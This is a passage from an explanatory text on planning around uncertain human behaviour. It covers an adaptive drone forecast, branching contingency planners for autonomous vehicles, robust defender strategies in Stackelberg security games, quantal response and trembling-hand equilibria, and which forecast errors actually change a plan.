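While she walks as expected, the forecast is a narrow strip along her route, so the drone can pass close by. When she departs from the model's predictions, the forecast spreads across the floor and the drone stays farther away. The program also gives older evidence about β less weight, so one detour does not make the drone permanently cautious.

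To test the adaptive method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the method with two versions that fixed β at 10 and at 0.05. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people had to avoid a spill that was missing from the drone's map, the adaptive method kept the drone further from them than either fixed version did, and the drone also arrived sooner. When people walked to a goal that was not on the drone's list, the adaptive method kept about the same distance as the others but was several seconds faster.

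These tests used recordings of people, so they leave out any reactions to the drone. The 1% limit also applies only to the most dangerous single moment, so the risk over the whole flight can exceed 1%. If ten moments each carried an independent 1% risk, the total would be nearly 10%. Fisac and colleagues accepted that their approximation is optimistic and relied on constant replanning to correct it.

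### Keeping several branches open

A wide forecast suits a person who might go anywhere, but often there are only two or three distinct possibilities, such as a driver giving way or not, and the person's behavior will show which is right within seconds. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews planners designed for this situation. These planners compute one trajectory for each thing the other driver might do, and all the trajectories share an initial stretch called the trunk. The vehicle follows the trunk until the branching time, when it should be clear which branch to take.

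A car that slows down early can wait longer before deciding whether to stop for a pedestrian. Suppose a car is 30 metres from a crossing and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. At 10 metres a second, it needs 10 metres to stop, so it can wait 2 seconds to see whether the pedestrian steps out. At 5 metres a second, it needs only 2.5 metres and can wait 5.5 seconds. Slowing down early makes the trip slightly longer whatever the pedestrian does, but it lets the car put off a decision that it might otherwise get wrong.

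*Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that calculates this limit. A neural network trained on recorded traffic supplies six forecasts for each nearby vehicle, with probabilities. For each forecast, the planner works out a corridor, meaning the positions the car could reach over the next four seconds without hitting anything. It merges corridors that largely overlap, leaving two or three branches, with a safe branch for every forecast. It then finds the trajectories with the lowest average penalty, weighting each branch by its probability. In one junction scene, it would have taken 1.7 seconds to predict the other vehicles' movements with enough certainty, but the chosen corridors allowed the car to wait only 0.9 seconds. The planner replaced the more ambitious corridor with a cautious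 one that left enough time.

Bouzidi and colleagues tested several planners on 100 simulated attempts to merge into traffic:

| Planner | Merged | Gave up | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the most likely forecast | 87 | 7 | 6 |
| Makes one plan that is safe for four forecasts | 87 | 13 | 0 |
| Gives each of four forecasts its own branch | 92 | 7 | 1 |
| Merges corridors into two branches | 96 | 4 | 0 |

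The first planner treats the most likely forecast as certain, as someone with a deterministic model would, and was involved in nearly all the collisions. The second avoided collisions by giving up more often, because it does not account for what it will learn in the next second. Planning with three branches worked no better than planning with two. A planner that never collided in 100 attempts could still have a true collision rate of up to about 3%. The other drivers were simulated and followed a standard formula for keeping their distance.

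When a robot plans around several people, their intentions rarely become clear at the same time. Suppose it has to pass two pedestrians, one behind the other. A planner with a single branching time must either commit to a plan when the first pedestrian's intention becomes clear, while the second's is still uncertain, or ignore the first's intention until both are clear. In *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games*, Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) gave the planner a separate branching time for each person. Its plan splits in two when the first intention becomes clear, and each branch splits again when the second does.

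In 100 simulated crossings, this raised the success rate from 66% to 94%. Both planners succeeded in 62 crossings. The new one succeeded in 32 where the old one failed, and the reverse happened in four. The new planner did worst when the second pedestrian followed the first closely and had the opposite intention, which left little time to adjust. Sometimes it had slowed too much to get past, and sometimes its calculation had not settled on a safe answer in time. It took an average of 0.46 seconds to plan each 0.2-second step, which was still too slow to run live on the test computer.

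These gains come from scenes designed to make intentions matter, and they are much smaller on a broader benchmark built from recorded city driving. *CoPlanner* (2025) describes a planner that generates three possible plans for the first four seconds, adds three continuations to each, and picks the plan with the best average score. Over 1,118 scenarios in which other cars could react, it scored 93.13 out of 100, compared with 92.90 for its closest rival. Replacing its branching method with ordinary sampling lowered the score only to 92.89. On a set of harder scenarios, it scored 78.6 and the rival scored 82.0. In most traffic, one good forecast is probably enough, and branching is worth the extra computation at the few moments when two very different things could happen next.

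Zheng and colleagues point out two further limits. First, a branching plan is safe only for behaviour that someone put in the tree, and the tree grows quickly. Four vehicles with two possible intentions each make 16 combinations, so planners have to prune the tree and may remove a branch they later need. Second, the planner must decide when an intention counts as known. They give 95% as an illustrative threshold, but its reliability depends on the forecaster's calibration. Even with perfect calibration, a car that committed at exactly 95% twenty times a day would be wrong about once a day. Zheng and colleagues therefore expect future vehicles to combine branching with a simpler safety system that overrides the plan when a collision is close. Widening the forecast, as the drone did, helps with behaviour missing from the tree, because it doesn't require a list of everything a person might do.

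Most of these tests use simulated people, partly because real ones could get hurt. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) describes an experiment in which people cross 20 times in front of a real vehicle, which its software limits to 0.2 metres a second. A safety passenger aborts the crossing if he sees a risk, and the pedestrian then counts as "dead" for that round. People may well be bolder in front of such a slow vehicle than in front of a car.

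### Guarding against an attacker who makes mistakes

Pedestrians usually want to avoid a collision, but an attacker in a security game wants the defender's plan to fail. The defender has too few guards to protect every target at once, so she decides how often to protect each one. The attacker observes these frequencies before choosing where to strike. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. The defender randomises her patrols so that the attacker cannot predict where the guards will be at a given time, but she still has to predict which target he will choose.

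Suppose a defender has one guard for a harbour and a warehouse. She loses 10 if an attacker hits the harbour while it is unguarded, and 1 if he hits the warehouse while it is unguarded. He gains 1 from hitting either unguarded target and nothing from a guarded one. If he always picks the target with the higher expected gain, she needs to guard the harbour only 51% of the time. He will then attack the warehouse, where he succeeds 51% of the time, so her average loss is 0.51.

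This plan depends on his noticing a tiny difference. The warehouse is worth 0.51 to him and the harbour 0.49, so an attacker who is even slightly careless will strike the harbour almost half the time, and her average loss rises to about 2.6. There are several ways to protect her against this:

- She can allow for any choice that is nearly as good for him as the best one. Pita and colleagues took this approach in *Robust Solutions to Stackelberg Games* (2010).
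- She can assume that he follows a logit rule and choose the patrols with the lowest average loss. Yang and colleagues did this in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2011).
- She can limit how much his mistakes cost her, without predicting which mistakes he will make. Pita and colleagues developed this idea in 2012 in an algorithm called MATCH. In one version, a mistake by the attacker may not cost her more than it costs him.
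- She can minimise her loss from the worst thing he could do.

The table applies each rule to the example. The logit attacker has a sensitivity of 5, and the first of the four rules above allows for any choice within 0.2 of the attacker's best.

| Defender's rule | Time spent guarding the harbour | Loss if he is perfect | Loss if he follows the logit rule | Loss if he picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
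| Assume a perfect attacker | 51% | 0.51 | 2.60 | 2.71 |
| Allow for near-best choices | 61% | 0.61 | 1.43 | 2.26 |
| Assume the logit rule | 80% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.40 |
| Limit the cost of mistakes | 85% | 0.85 | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| Minimise the worst loss | 91% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Planning for a perfect attacker improves the defender's result by at most 0.4 if she is right about him and worsens it by about 1.8 if he chooses at random. The logit plan is best against the attacker it is designed for, but a plan that limits the loss from mistakes does almost as well against him and better against a random attacker.

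Researchers have tested these rules on people who play the attacker for small payments. Yang and colleagues found that the logit plans did better than the earlier plans of Pita and colleagues. MATCH then did better than the logit plans, and the survey *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) calls it the best algorithm up to 2013. That result suggested that modeling the attacker was not worth the effort.

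Nguyen and colleagues disputed this in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (2013), with experiments on more than 500 people. They kept the logit rule but changed its inputs. In their model, SUQR, the attacker judges a target by a weighted sum of its reward, its penalty and how often it is guarded, rather than by its expected value. The researchers estimate the weights from past games. Plans based on this model did better than MATCH. When the players were security experts, who chose more rationally than the online players, the plans also did better than ones that assume a perfect attacker. Guarding against mistakes in general was therefore the better choice only until models described people's mistakes well enough.

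The survey notes that SUQR describes a whole population because each player makes too few choices to fit an individual model. *The Impact of Humanoid Affect Expression on Human Behavior* (2018) instead estimates a separate sensitivity for each player from his choices over all rounds of a game. A real defender, however, may see an attacker strike only once. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) studies such a case, in which a defender tries to deceive an attacker about a network of computers and physical equipment. Replacing the perfect attacker with a logit one made the defender's plans more robust to many kinds of wrong assumption. But the sensitivity came from experiments on physical security, and nobody has yet estimated it from real attacks on computers.

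### Equilibria with mistakes built in

In a security game, only the defender plans around the other side's mistakes. But when each person's choice depends on what the others will do, everyone may have to allow for everyone else's mistakes. The usual starting point is Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. It assumes that nobody makes mistakes, so it can be a poor guide.

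Suppose two colleagues each decide whether to go to the canteen or stay at their desks. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet there and 0 otherwise. Both going is a Nash equilibrium. So is both staying, because neither gains by going if the other is certain to stay.

Reinhard Selten proposed in 1975 that an equilibrium should survive small mistakes. If each colleague has even a one-in-a-million chance of going to the canteen by mistake, the other does better by going, so the equilibrium in which neither goes fails the test. Game theorists call an equilibrium that passes the test trembling-hand perfect. The concept uses the possibility of mistakes to rule out equilibria that depend on there being none. It does not predict any mistakes, because Selten let the chance of one shrink towards zero.

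Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, keeps the mistakes in the forecast. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024) describes its players as "better" responding instead of best responding. Each person follows a logit rule, and each correctly expects the others to do the same. In the canteen game, going is worth *p* to each colleague if the other goes with probability *p*, so with a sensitivity of λ the equilibrium must satisfy

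*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−λ*p*))

With λ = 1, the only solution is about 66%. With λ = 5, it is about 99%. The concepts differ in another way if going alone has a small cost, such as 0.1 for the wasted walk:

| Cost of going alone | Nash equilibrium | Trembling-hand perfect | Quantal response, λ = 1 | Quantal response, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both go, or both stay | Both go | Each goes 66% of the time | Each goes 99% of the time |
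| 0.1 | Both go, or both stay | Both go, or both stay | Each goes 65% of the time | Each goes 99% of the time |

(The table leaves out equilibria in which people randomize on purpose.) Once going alone costs 0.1, the walk is worthwhile only if a colleague expects at least a 9% chance of company, and the tiny mistakes Selten assumes are too rare to provide that. We can then no longer use his test to choose between the two outcomes, but the quantal response forecast hardly changes.

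The difference is large for a third colleague whose plan needs both of them in the canteen. If neither loses anything by going alone, Selten's concept implies that both will be there, while quantal response with λ = 1 implies that this will happen only 43% of the time. But the colleague needs an estimate of λ, which may not carry over from one game to another. Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok showed in 2008 that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in a single game if a researcher can assume any pattern of noise. Its forecasts are therefore informative only if the researcher fixes the noise in advance, for example by using a logit rule with a λ estimated from other people's choices.

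### Errors that change the plan

All these methods need a forecasting model. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) shows that the obvious choice, the model with the smallest average error, can be a very bad one. The experiment involves no people. A program moves around an 8-by-8 grid, where it has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 moves. Twelve numbers describe the situation. Six matter for the task, such as the positions of the program and the key, and the other six are distractions, such as whether a flickering light is on.

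The program uses a model to simulate every sequence of four moves. It makes the first move of the best sequence, then checks the real grid and plans again. Wang and colleagues gave it models that were correct except for noise, and controlled where the noise went. One model had an average error of 0.151, all of it in the distractions, and the program reached the goal 97% of the time, as often as with a perfect model. Another had almost the same average error, 0.152, but much of it was in the numbers that matter, and the program reached the goal 37% of the time.

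Small errors in the important numbers did no harm either. The planner rounds each imagined position to the nearest square, so an error changes its decision only if it moves the position into another square. With noise of 0.1 squares per move, the program still succeeded 97% of the time, but its success rate fell to 69% at 0.25 squares and 37% at 0.35. Independent errors roughly double over four imagined moves, so an error of 0.1 squares grows to 0.2, which rarely moves a position into another square, while 0.35 grows to 0.7, which often does.

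This is why errors near a decision boundary matter most. A half-metre error in a pedestrian's forecast position makes no difference while she is five metres from the road but may be fatal when she is at the kerb. Likewise, an error in the supplier's estimated chance of a departure matters only if it moves the estimate across a threshold such as 25%.

An estimate on the wrong side of a boundary doesn't always do much harm, however. If the true chance of a departure is 26% and the planner estimates 24%, she chooses the wrong plan, but her average loss is only 0.2 higher (8.2 instead of 8) because the two plans are almost equally good. If the true chance is 50%, the same estimate raises her average loss by 5. A small error near a boundary does serious damage only where the outcome changes abruptly, as it does at the kerb, or where the planner repeats the mistake many times, as the program did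 when it kept missing the key.

Which errors matter also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues added a second task in which a colour showed which of two goals was safe. Noise in a model's colour had been harmless in the first task, but in the second the model's success rate fell from 97% to 82%. A forecaster therefore cannot judge how good a model of people is for planning without knowing the plan. A model that predicts a thousand festival visitors well but the farmer who owns the field badly could have an excellent average score and still be a poor basis for a plan that depends on the farmer.

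Wang and colleagues proposed scoring models only on the numbers that matter. Across their 55 models, this score predicted success far better than total error did. But it failed for models that learned from data instead of receiving artificial noise. The learned model with the best score succeeded only 4% of the time. Another model had small average errors on everything, but its training data contained very few cases of the program picking up the key, so it never learned what happens next, and the program never reached the goal. Departures by people are also rare, so a low average error can hide a failure to predict them, as high accuracy did with the evictions.
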